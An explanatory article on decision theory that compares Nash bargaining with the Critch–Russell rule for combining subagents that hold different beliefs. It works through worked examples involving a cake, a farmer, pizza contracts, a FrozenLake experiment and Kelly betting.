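# Nash bargaining among subagents with different beliefs, as an alternative to letting bets decide influence

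## Agents made of parts that disagree, and the tools for combining them

Nash bargaining among subagents is a proposed way for an agent to make decisions when its parts disagree about both facts and goals. Decision theory usually describes an agent with one set of probabilities and one utility function. In a subagent model, the agent has several parts, each with its own beliefs and utility function, that share control of the agent's actions. The model must include a rule for dividing that control.

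Subagents with different beliefs can be combined into one agent through betting or bargaining. When they bet against each other, control passes over time to whichever predicts best, and the whole agent comes to act on a single pooled set of probabilities. Under the alternative, the subagents bargain for shares of control, which they keep even when their predictions are wrong. This preserves minority views, but the resulting agent does not maximize expected utility, the usual standard of rational choice. Both approaches rely on tools that mathematicians and economists developed between 1944 and 1955, mostly with groups of people in mind.

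### Why one agent may have several parts

The simplest case is an agent with one goal and more than one hypothesis about how the world works. For example, a farmer may consider two hypotheses, that next summer will be dry or that it will be wet, and each favours a different crop. We can model each hypothesis as a subagent that believes it and wants a good harvest. These subagents share a utility function but have different priors, which are the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence.

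Goals can conflict too. Someone who wants both a quiet life and a demanding career may be certain what each of two jobs would be like and still be torn over which to accept. A model of her would have two subagents with the same prior but different utility functions.

People who jointly own a machine may differ in both their beliefs and their goals. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies an agent that acts for two or more "principals", who might be individuals, companies or states. Its examples include office software jointly controlled by a team and a security system shared by several nations. Critch's main motive was to make joint ownership of powerful AI systems attractive enough that nations would prefer it to racing each other.

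Economists routinely go in the opposite direction and model households, firms and governments as single rational actors, as Dietrich (2021) points out in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*. Dietrich asks whether such an actor could really emerge from members with conflicting attitudes. The algebra is the same whether the members are voters, companies or hypotheses, so results about committees also apply to subagents.

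In these models, a subagent's influence can be a weight or a resource. With influence weights, the whole agent scores each option by multiplying each subagent's expected utility by that subagent's weight and adding up the results. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, a gain of 3 units for the first subagent exactly offsets a loss of 7 units for the second. A resource could be a budget that each subagent may spend on the actions it favours. An internal bet is an agreement that moves weight or resources between subagents according to what the agent later observes. A guaranteed share is the part of its weight or resources that a subagent keeps however its predictions turn out.

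### Expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. If a lottery p gives outcomes x₁ to xₖ with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, then

U(p) = p₁U(x₁) + … + pₖU(xₖ).

Suppose Alice values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. She would rather have half a cake for certain than a coin toss between a whole cake and nothing, because the toss has an expected utility of 15.

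John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for this way of choosing in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It starts from four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are summarized in *VNM Theorem*, a reference page on the rationality forum LessWrong. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing the same third option into two lotteries doesn't change which one the agent prefers. For example, if Alice prefers half a cake to the coin toss, she must also prefer "half a cake if this die shows six, otherwise tea" to "the coin toss if this die shows six, otherwise tea".

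The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent whose preferences obey all four axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function U. The only other functions that represent the same preferences in this form are aU + b, where a is positive and b is any constant (Mongin and Pivato 2018, *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*).

So Alice's 0, 20 and 30 could just as well be 0, 2 and 3, or 5, 25 and 35. In each case, half a cake lies two thirds of the way from nothing to a whole cake, so she would trade it for a two-in-three chance of the whole. The numbers can't be used to compare her 30 with somebody else's 30. Adding up the utilities of different parties therefore requires a common scale from some other source.

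The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. That suits roulette, where everyone can work out the odds, which economists call "risk". In a horse race, nobody has the odds in advance, which they call "uncertainty". In 1954 Leonard Savage developed a theory for uncertainty that derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. The formula for expected utility is the same in both theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that nothing in the formalism forces us to read the probabilities as degrees of belief rather than as objective chances. The difference starts to matter once there are several agents. Mongin and Pivato observe that under risk they all use the same probabilities, while under uncertainty each typically has its own.

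### Harsanyi's theorem, and the assumption it needs

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi assumed that the preferences under risk of each member of a group, and of the group as a whole, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He also assumed a Pareto condition, that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. For two members, it is w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, with fixed weights.

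Critch and Russell restate the result for an agent that follows a policy, a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives one subagent higher expected utility, by its own beliefs, without giving another subagent less by its own. When two subagents with utility functions U₁ and U₂ share the same beliefs, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximizes the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ for some fixed weights w₁ and w₂.

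We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with one subagent's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. The agent may choose between policies at random, so every point on a straight line between two achievable points is also achievable, and the achievable points form a convex shape. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge. A straight line can be drawn through any point on that edge without cutting into the shape, and the line's slope gives the weights.

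Suppose a second person, Bob, values cake as Alice does, and that Alice has a weight of r and Bob a weight of 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it evenly scores 20 whatever r is. The even split therefore scores highest when r is between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, one of them gets the whole cake. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine r.

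The ruler argument works even if the two subagents hold different beliefs, provided each measures its expected utility by its own. Shared beliefs enter one step later. If both use the same probabilities, then

w₁E[U₁] + w₂E[U₂] = E[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂],

and the pair can pass for a single agent with one prior and one utility function. New evidence does not disturb this arrangement, because the two had assigned the same probability to whatever the agent observed, and a factor common to both terms makes no difference to which action comes out on top. If their beliefs differ, the two expectations on the left use different probabilities and no longer merge. The assumption that fails is the common prior.

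The failure is general. As Dietrich summarizes it, a theorem Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 shows that no group preference of the expected-utility form satisfies the Pareto principle once members' beliefs differ. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) lists related results, going back to 1979, showing that the Pareto principle and utilitarian aggregation are compatible only if everyone shares a prior. Mongin and Pivato regard this as a challenge to any use of Harsanyi's theorems, because most economists treat Savage's framework, which allows beliefs to differ, as canonical. Subagents that represent rival hypotheses are about as far from sharing a prior as possible. Critch and Russell replace Harsanyi's theorem with one that covers such subagents, in which Pareto-optimal policies in effect settle bets between the parties.

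### The Nash bargaining solution

Harsanyi's theorem specifies the form a group's choices must take but not which weights to use. Five years earlier, John Nash had approached joint decisions differently in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way, and asked what each should expect to get. He idealized them as highly rational, equally skilled bargainers who fully know each other's tastes.

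The theory needs a set of feasible agreements and a disagreement point, which is what each party expects to get if they reach no bargain. Write u₁ and u₂ for the parties' expected utilities under an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ for their expected utilities without one. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement, among those that leave neither party worse off than no deal, that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

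A weighted version allows for unequal bargaining power. It maximizes (u₁ − d₁)^a × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − a), where a lies between 0 and 1. Setting a to one half gives the ordinary solution.

Nash derived the product from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists four:

- Pareto optimality: the parties never settle for an agreement if another would make one of them better off and neither worse off.
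- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- Scale invariance: measuring one party's utility in other units, or from another zero, does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options drop out but the agreed one remains, the parties stay with it.

The ordinary Nash solution is the only rule that meets all four axioms. Without symmetry, the weighted versions also qualify. Economists have argued most about the last axiom, because a party that had hoped for one of the options that drop out may not consider it irrelevant.

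To prove this for two parties, we set both disagreement payoffs to zero and choose units so that the agreement with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because the line from (1, 1) to any such agreement would pass through points whose product exceeds 1. We can therefore enlarge the set of options to a symmetric area bounded by the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, where Pareto optimality and symmetry force the solution to be (1, 1). By the last axiom, the solution stays the same when we remove the added options.

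In the units used in the proof, the Nash agreement also maximizes the unweighted sum of gains. In the original units, it maximizes a weighted sum in which each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain from the agreement. Bargaining thus supplies the influence weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves unspecified. But these weights depend on which options are available, so an agent that always maximizes the product of gains can violate the independence axiom.

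Kıbrıs gives an example that shows how rescaling a utility affects the formula. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union during its accession. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The product t(1 − t) is largest at t = 1/2. Doubling the Union's payoff to 2(1 − t) doubles the product at every tariff, so it is still largest at 1/2. An unweighted sum of the payoffs equals 1 at every tariff before the doubling, but afterwards it equals 2 − t, which is largest when the tariff is zero and the Union gets everything. To restore the original sum, someone would have to halve the Union's weight.

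A real change in attitudes to risk changes the Nash agreement. If the candidate's payoff is the square root of t, the candidate is more averse to risk and the agreed tariff drops to 1/3. Unequal bargaining power also changes the agreement. In the original example, the weighted solution sets the tariff equal to the candidate's exponent, so an exponent of 3/4 gives a tariff of 3/4.

Nash's bargainers agree on all probabilities, but his formula does not require this. Each subagent can use its own prior to calculate its expected gain from a policy, and the subagents can then look for the policy with the largest product of gains. They have to agree only on the odds of any coin or die they use to mix policies. They can therefore still bargain where Harsanyi's theorem does not hold.

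### Alice, Bob and the cake

Critch and Russell devised a small example in which the parties have similar tastes and opposite beliefs. Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and a robot they own jointly will divide it. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole at 30.

Neither has seen the cake. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green, and Bob gives the reverse odds. In an earlier version of the story, from *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), they disagree about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors. In both versions, each knows exactly what the other believes. They have had the chance to learn from their disagreement, and neither wants to revise their beliefs any further.

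Alice and Bob must choose the robot's policy before it sees the colour of the cake, and the robot will see the colour before it acts. With two colours and three ways to divide the cake, there are nine deterministic policies, and the robot can also pick among them at random. Three of the nine ignore the colour, and the other six make the division depend on it. Alice and Bob must decide whether the division should depend on the colour, even though each of them likes red and green cake equally.

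## The case for letting bets decide influence

Alice and Bob would both rather let the colour decide who gets the cake than split it evenly. Suppose they tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice is 90% sure of red, so she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob is 90% sure of green, so he also expects 27. Cutting the cake in half would give each of them only 20 for certain.

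In effect, they are betting cake on the colour. Critch and Russell compare this to two people who bet $100 on the year Michael Jackson was born. Neither has any other use for the answer, but whoever is holding the money must now look it up to settle the bet.

Whatever the colour turns out to be, one of them gets 30 and the other nothing, while an even split would have given them a total of 40. One can therefore dispute whether such a bet is a real gain, but it is a gain by their own beliefs. Each knows exactly what the other thinks and still wants to bet, so forbidding it would overrule both of them.

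A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can't carry out this bet. Neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour, so the weighted sums are the same for a red cake as for a green one. Whatever the colour, the robot therefore halves the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and outside that range it gives the whole cake to the person with the larger weight. At exactly one third, the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice still can't expect more than 20. The same is true for Bob at two thirds. Every such rule is therefore worse than the bet for at least one of them, by that person's own beliefs.

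Alice and Bob must disagree enough to make the bet worthwhile. Half a cake is worth two thirds as much to them as a whole one, so each must be more than two-thirds sure of winning. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and both would rather have half the cake, which is worth 20.

### The Critch–Russell theorem

Critch and Russell prove a general result about which policies are Pareto-optimal when the parties have different priors. The proof starts from the same picture as Harsanyi's theorem, except that each party uses its own prior to calculate its expected utility. For the cake, five of the nine deterministic policies are corners of the upper right edge:

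| If red, cake goes to | If green, cake goes to | Alice expects | Bob expects | Best when Alice's starting weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | 30 | 0 | above 18/19 |
| Alice | both, half each | 29 | 18 | 9/11 to 18/19 |
| Alice | Bob | 27 | 27 | 2/11 to 9/11 |
| both, half each | Bob | 18 | 29 | 1/19 to 2/11 |
| Bob | Bob | 0 | 30 | below 1/19 |

Always splitting the cake evenly gives the point (20, 20), which lies well inside the edge. The achievable points again form a convex shape, so every point on the edge maximizes w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some pair of weights that add up to 1, where E₁ and E₂ are averages under each party's own prior. The full bet is the best policy when Alice's weight is between about 0.18 and 0.82.

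Each weight can also be read as a prior probability that the corresponding subagent's model is true. Imagine that someone tosses a biased coin before the agent acts, and the agent never sees how it lands. With probability w₁, the world works as the first subagent believes and only that subagent's utility function counts. With probability w₂, the same is true of the second subagent. The expected utility of a policy is then w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], which is the same sum that picks out a point on the edge. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal for the two subagents if and only if it is the best policy for a single decision-maker with these priors facing the imaginary problem.

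We can now use the standard theory of how a single agent should act over time. According to a principle due to the mathematician Richard Bellman, the best policy takes the best action at each point given what has happened so far, without regard to what might have happened instead. What has happened so far is also evidence about how the coin fell. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a subagent's model is true, given the observations, is proportional to its starting weight times the probability that its prior gave to those observations. So after observing o, the agent should choose the action that maximizes

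w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

Here P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities the two priors gave to everything the agent has observed, given the actions it took. By the theorem, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it follows this rule at every step for some pair of starting weights. The agent uses each subagent's own beliefs to judge what is good for that subagent, and multiplies each subagent's starting weight by the probability that subagent gave to the evidence. The result also holds for more than two subagents.

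Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake is red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so after rescaling to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. At 60% confidence, her weight would rise only to 0.6 and the even split would still score highest. If the two had the same prior, the weights would never change, which is the case Harsanyi's theorem covers.

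The theorem assumes that the agent remembers everything it has seen and done, and that both parties know its policy. Critch and Russell also consider it critical that the parties, like Alice and Bob, know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own further.

### One agent with a mixture prior

The decision-maker in the imaginary problem has a single probability distribution over what it will observe, the mixture prior w₁P₁ + w₂P₂. It maximizes expected utility, so it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence. The policy it adopts at the start remains the best by its own standards after every observation, so it never has a reason to reopen the agreement.

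When the subagents share a utility function, letting bets decide influence amounts to ordinary Bayesian reasoning. A farmer who wonders whether next summer will be dry or wet can treat the two subagents' influence weights as the probabilities of the two hypotheses. A forecast of drought raises the weight of the dry hypothesis, and she plants accordingly. Subagents can produce the same shifts by Kelly betting, in which each bets to maximize the expected logarithm of its wealth.

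When the subagents have different goals, the combined agent's utility function depends on whose model is true as well as on what happens. Only Alice's share of the cake counts if her model is true, and only Bob's counts if his is. This lets the construction avoid Mongin's impossibility theorem, which concerns groups whose utility depends on outcomes alone. It also means that a subagent that is right about the facts gains more say over the goals, even though predicting a cake's colour well has no obvious bearing on who ought to eat it. Critch and Russell describe the weight changes as algebraically similar to Bayesian updating but different in meaning. They derive the changes from what both parties want at the outset and do not claim that good predictors have better values.

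### How a subagent agrees to lose its influence

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, imagine that Alice is 90% sure the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, while Bob is 80% sure they won't. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the Horsemen arrive, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.2, which leaves Alice with 82% of the total. If the Horsemen stay away, Alice keeps only 11%. Although they can't both be right, each expects, by their own odds, to end up with about 75% of the weight on average, so each has a reason to agree to this arrangement.

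A long-lived agent settles a bet like this whenever it observes something that its subagents had given different probabilities. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI research, Critch described how a party with very inaccurate beliefs loses a little control because of them at every time step, for as long as the system runs. The party agreed to this arrangement because it trusted those beliefs.

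Critch argues on practical grounds that letting bets decide influence makes agreement more likely. Each party will compare the joint plan with what it could do alone, so if the plan could be improved for one party without hurting the other, that party may reject a deal that a small change would have saved. A Pareto-optimal plan already includes every such improvement, which requires bets when the parties' beliefs differ enough. But Critch does not recommend the result as a rule for sharing control. He told Filan that he sees it as a description of what Pareto-optimality requires, and that it can be unfair to people who agree under a misconception. He would like the parties to share information first, so that fewer of them bet on mistaken beliefs.

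This gradual loss of influence happens after the subagents pool their priors, which they do when they settle on a policy. From the time they settle, the whole agent acts on the mixture prior, even if it never learns anything that distinguishes one subagent's model from another's. For example, two subagents that disagree only about events after the agent's last decision will pool their priors but keep their starting weights throughout.

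Influence converges on the best predictor later, if at all, depending on the evidence. Suppose two subagents start with equal weight, and one thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads while the other thinks 50%. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the first has more than 400 times the weight of the second. It has nearly all the influence even though its estimate was also too low, because weight goes to whichever prior gave the observed results the higher probability. The second subagent could still recover if later tosses favoured it, but a subagent that gives zero probability to something that then happens loses all its weight permanently.

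### The frozen lake experiment

Desai and colleagues built a simple agent of this kind and tested it in a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard environment for testing learning algorithms. The agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid and earns a reward when it reaches a goal. When the lake is slippery, each move has a 20% chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

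In the experiment, an agent moved on a grid on behalf of two principals. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the lake was slippery. The researchers computed a policy for the mixture of the two models and ran it once in each kind of world to see whether the agent would settle the bet as the theorem predicts.

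In the world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2 in the top right corner. Each successful move made the slippery model less likely. By frame 9, it had seen eight successful moves in a row, and it turned and went to goal 1. Principal 1 had given those eight successes a probability of 1, while Principal 2 had given them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the evidence had multiplied Principal 1's weight relative to Principal 2's by about six.

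In the slippery world, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. The two runs differed because of how confident the principals were. A model that allows for failures loses weight gradually when none occur, but a model that rules them out loses all its weight after a single failure.

The researchers also estimated how the losing principal would judge its prospects over time, since a party that expects little from the agent may want to end the cooperation. At each point on the two paths, they ran 100 simulations using the losing principal's model and averaged the rewards. Principal 2 expected a good chance of success until frame 9, when the agent changed course and the estimate dropped sharply. Principal 1 saw no chance of success after the first slip.

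The two runs illustrate the theorem on one small map, and the principals in them had no way to back out. Critch and Russell acknowledge that contracts with built-in bets will help only if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. A party that agreed at the start may stop cooperating once it has lost.

### Why separate subagents may merge

The theorem describes what subagents get if they bargain their way to a Pareto-optimal policy. A separate argument holds that subagents who start with no such agreement will be under pressure to make one. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, consider a pair who must share a pizza and swap it for another only if both of them prefer the new one. They value the toppings as follows:

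| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The pair will swap mushroom for pepperoni, because both prefer pepperoni. They won't swap mushroom for anchovy, because John vetoes it. They also won't swap anchovy for pepperoni, because David vetoes that. As a single agent, the pair has incomplete preferences. We can't treat the missing preferences as indifference, because anchovy would then have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, and the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

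In an earlier essay, *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argued that there is nothing wrong with such preferences. A committee whose members all have a veto will never pay to trade in circles, so nobody can drain its resources that way, even though no utility function describes its choices. Wentworth thought financial markets worked similarly, because what a market does depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders. He later changed his mind because the model had left out contracts.

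A contract can make both John and David better off on average. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and get a final offer of anchovy, or to have anchovy and get a final offer of pepperoni. With their vetoes in place, they refuse both offers and finish with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which is worth an average of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. Now suppose John agrees in advance to accept anchovy in place of mushroom, and David agrees to accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. They then finish with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises John's average to 2 and David's to 2.5.

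The contract may need adjusting if one offer is more common than the other. If the pair is twice as likely to face the choice between anchovy and pepperoni as the other choice, David gains nothing from the contract above, because he gives up anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. When the two sign, a coin toss decides whether David gives up his veto. The overall chance of getting anchovy is then the same as without the contract, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces some mushroom pizzas, which benefits them both.

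Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any agent that prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Such an agent can always gain by filling in its missing preferences, possibly at random, so that it gets B more often, A less often, and C just as often as before. If no three options are related in this way, we can sort the options into ranked tiers and use the rank as a utility function. An agent that keeps making contracts that improve its outcomes therefore stops only when a utility function describes its choices. In this simple form of the argument, the utility function only ranks the options.

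The argument assumes that subagents can make binding contracts and that their negotiations do not break down. It also assumes that subagents look ahead when they sign a contract but consider only the current offer when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is odd, but suggest that the description might fit an agent whose preferences a designer or evolution has shaped in advance.

Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that let people shut them down, objected to this assumption in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*. A pair of subagents that plans ahead can reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for both and better for one. If they know that pepperoni is coming, they will accept anchovy to get it, without filling in any preferences. Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know which offers are coming.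 Thornley answered that they can apply the same rule to the probabilities of future offers. If Thornley is right, contracts are one way to avoid the losses in the pizza example, but subagents could also avoid them by planning together, which would let them keep their incomplete preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the subagents have the same beliefs about which offers will come. If John expects many offers of anchovy and David expects few, there may be no randomized contract that suits them both. Wentworth and Lorell leave this case open, but note that differing beliefs make new contracts possible, including bets and insurance. The Critch–Russell theorem covers those contracts. If subagents can commit to a complete policy before the evidence arrives, and keep negotiating until no change would please them both, they will reach the policy of a single expected-utility maximizer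 with a mixture prior.

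## The case for guaranteed shares

Under the Critch–Russell rule, a subagent that keeps predicting badly loses almost all its influence, even over goals unrelated to its predictions. Several writers have proposed arrangements that protect subagents from some or all of this loss. Two statisticians who were thinking about committees proposed an early one.

### A bargain among statisticians

*Multi-Bayesian Statistical Decision Theory* (Weerahandi and Zidek, 1981) considers a group of people who must make one decision, although each has their own prior and utility function. If their utility functions match, they can average their priors and decide as a single person would. If they want very different things, they are unlikely to agree however long they discuss it, and they will have to compromise.

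The proposed compromise is the weighted Nash solution, with one exponent for each member and each member's expected gain calculated from their own beliefs. The members know each other's beliefs and utilities, and they may not bluff or make threats. They can toss a coin to choose between options, or do nothing, which is the disagreement point. Any member can veto a decision they expect to leave them worse off than doing nothing, so the group may fail to agree on anything.

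If the exponents are unequal, the members agree on them in advance. A member who doubts their own judgement can accept a smaller exponent, and can insist on a larger one for a colleague they consider an expert. Weerahandi and Zidek concede that it is unclear exactly how to choose unequal exponents. The formula does not change any exponent when a member's predictions fail.

The farmer example shows how this differs from a mixture prior. Suppose one of her subagents puts the chance of a dry summer at 90% and the other puts it at 30%. Both value the right crop at 1 and the wrong crop, or no crop, at 0. If the farmer averages the two priors, she puts the chance of a dry summer at 60% and plants the dry-weather crop. Under the Nash solution with equal exponents, she chooses at random, planting the dry-weather crop with 81% probability and the other crop otherwise. The chance of a good harvest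 rises from 30% to 37.5% by the second subagent's beliefs and falls from 90% to 75% by the first's. It also falls from 60% to about 56% by the mixture prior, because the second subagent now has some influence on the decision.

Weerahandi and Zidek derive a test for choices like this. The group acts on a hypothesis without randomizing if the members' odds against it average no more than one. The farmer's subagents put the odds against a dry summer at 1/9 and 7/3, which average about 1.2, so she has to randomize. If the second subagent thought the chance of a dry summer was 40%, the average would drop to about 0.8 and she would plant the dry-weather crop. A group that would rather not randomize can keep collecting data until its members agree closely enough to pass the test.

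Much the same happens when two people estimate a number. Each person's beliefs form a bell curve, with the same width but a different centre, and each scores a guess by the height of their own curve at that point. If the centres are no more than two standard deviations apart, the Nash solution is the midpoint. If they are further apart, it is a fair coin toss between two guesses, one near each centre. With centres three standard deviations apart, the midpoint would give each person about 32% of the maximum score, while the coin toss gives each an expected 51%.

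In a follow-up, *Elements of Multi-Bayesian Decision Theory* (1983), the same two statisticians tested several proposed solutions by subsampling the group. Only the Nash solution was also optimal under this test.

The Nash solution protects everyone because the product of the members' gains falls to zero if any member gains nothing. But it measures each member's gain on that member's own scale, so it can divide money very unequally. Suppose two people are dividing 100 chips, which the first can cash in for $1 each and the second for $99 each. The Nash solution gives them 50 chips each, worth $50 to the first and $4,950 to the second. Weerahandi and Zidek acknowledge that a more natural division might give 99 chips to the first and 1 to the second, so that each person gets $99.

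### Possible selves as owners

Scott Garrabrant, who studies the theory of rational agents, applied Nash bargaining to a single person who does not know what will happen. His essay series *Geometric Rationality* (2022) discusses methods that tend to maximize the expected logarithm of quantities such as wealth.

In the main example, the narrator sits with his eyes closed in front of a coin that he knows has a 60% chance of landing heads. Someone who doesn't know this offers to take either side of a bet at even odds. The narrator has $100. To maximize his expected wealth, he should bet it all on heads, which would leave him with $200 or nothing.

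Garrabrant suggests that the narrator is acting on behalf of two possible selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. Each self's stake in the decision equals the probability that it will exist, so the tails-self owns 40% of the money. Betting everything on heads takes $40 from the tails-self for the greater good, because the heads-self is more likely to exist and benefit. If each self controls its own money, $60 goes on heads and $40 on tails. The two bets partly cancel, so the narrator has in effect bet $20 on heads.

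Two friends are sitting at the same table. Kelly has $100 and is 90% sure of tails. Marge has $200 and thinks that the narrator and Kelly are equally likely to be right, so she puts the chance of tails at 65%. All three divide their money between their possible selves in the same way:

| Bettor | Starts with | Chance of heads | Net bet | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator | $100 | 60% | $20 on heads | $120 | $80 |
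| Kelly | $100 | 10% | $80 on tails | $20 | $180 |
| Marge | $200 | 35% | $60 on tails | $140 | $260 |

Marge's bet equals the combined bets of the other two, so we can treat the narrator and Kelly as one agent with $200, whose beliefs are the wealth-weighted average of theirs. This would not work if everyone bet all their money on the outcome they thought more likely, because Marge would put $200 on tails while the narrator's and Kelly's bets would cancel out.

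Suppose the coin lands heads. The narrator now has six times as much money as Kelly. Marge had treated their views as equally likely hypotheses. The narrator gave heads a 60% chance and Kelly gave it 10%, so by Bayes' rule Marge now considers the narrator's view six times as likely as Kelly's. Her probability of heads for the next toss becomes 37/70, or about 53%, and she bets $8 of her remaining $140 on heads. The narrator bets $24 on heads and Kelly bets $16 on tails, so their net bet again equals Marge's.

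We can split the first round into a bet with the outsider and an internal bet. Together, the narrator and Kelly bet the outsider $60 on tails, $30 each, and they bet each other $50 at even odds. When the coin lands heads, each loses $30 to the outsider and Kelly pays the narrator $50, which leaves the narrator with $120 and Kelly with $20. The internal bet moves control over the pair's money exactly as Bayes' rule moves probability between two hypotheses.

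Garrabrant reaches the same bets through Nash bargaining. The narrator's two possible selves bargain over how much to stake. Each values every dollar equally, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. Their exponents are their probabilities. If H is the narrator's wealth after heads and T his wealth after tails, they maximize

H^0.6 × T^0.4.

The logarithm of this product is 0.6 log H + 0.4 log T, which is the expected logarithm of his wealth. Nash bargaining between possible selves whose utility is linear in wealth is therefore equivalent to Kelly betting. At even odds, H and T always add up to $200, and the product is largest when H is $120 and T is $80.

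Bargaining improves on simply dividing the money when bets are less than fair. Suppose a winning bet pays only 95 cents for each dollar staked. If the selves still put $60 on heads and $40 on tails, the narrator finishes with $117 after heads or $78 after tails. These two bets mostly cancel. The Nash solution is a single bet of $17.89 on heads, which still leaves him with $117 after heads but gives him $82.11 after tails.

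The usual argument for Kelly betting is that, after enough bets, someone who bets differently will almost certainly be poorer than someone who bets this way. If the narrator staked everything on heads ten times in a row, he would have a 0.6% chance of finishing with $102,400 and otherwise finish with nothing. Garrabrant's argument applies even to a single bet. He compares maximizing expected wealth to maximizing total utility in a society, which might mean giving everything to one person who gets far more out of it than anyone else.

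A defender of expected utility can recommend the same bets without claiming that possible selves own anything. If the narrator's utility were the logarithm of his wealth, he would also stake $20. Someone who argues from ownership therefore has to show that he should stake only $20 even if every dollar is worth the same to him. The ownership argument will persuade people who see their possible futures as separate parties with claims against each other, but others can reply that the narrator will have only one of these futures and has already taken their probabilities into account.

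Kelly betting prevents sudden ruin, but it does not guarantee anyone a fixed share. Each time the coin lands heads, Kelly keeps a fifth of her money. After three heads in a row, she has 80 cents and the narrator has $172.80. She always has something left because she never rules heads out, but her share of the pair's money has dropped from half to less than half a percent. This bargaining argument therefore leads to the same shifts in influence as the case for betting.

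### Half-Kelly betting as a subsidy

Some people think Kelly betting is still too risky and stake only half as much. Garrabrant interprets half-Kelly betting as dividing wealth between two subagents. One trusts the bettor's judgement and makes Kelly bets on it. The other defers to the market and never bets, because it expects no gain at market odds. In the coin example, each would have $50. The subagent that trusts the narrator's judgement would bet $10 on heads, half of what the narrator staked before.

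If the coin lands heads, that subagent has $60 and the one that defers to the market still has $50. If they kept these amounts, the first would have about 55% of the influence over the next bet, as Bayes' rule recommends. A half-Kelly bettor instead divides the $110 equally again, which transfers $5 from the winner to the subagent that defers to the market. If the coin lands tails, the transfer goes the other way, because the subagent that made the bet has only $40 left.

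The subsidy keeps shares fixed by reversing the internal bet after each round. If the bettor knows better than the market, most of these transfers will go to the subagent that defers to the market, and they will continue no matter how long the market's record is worse.

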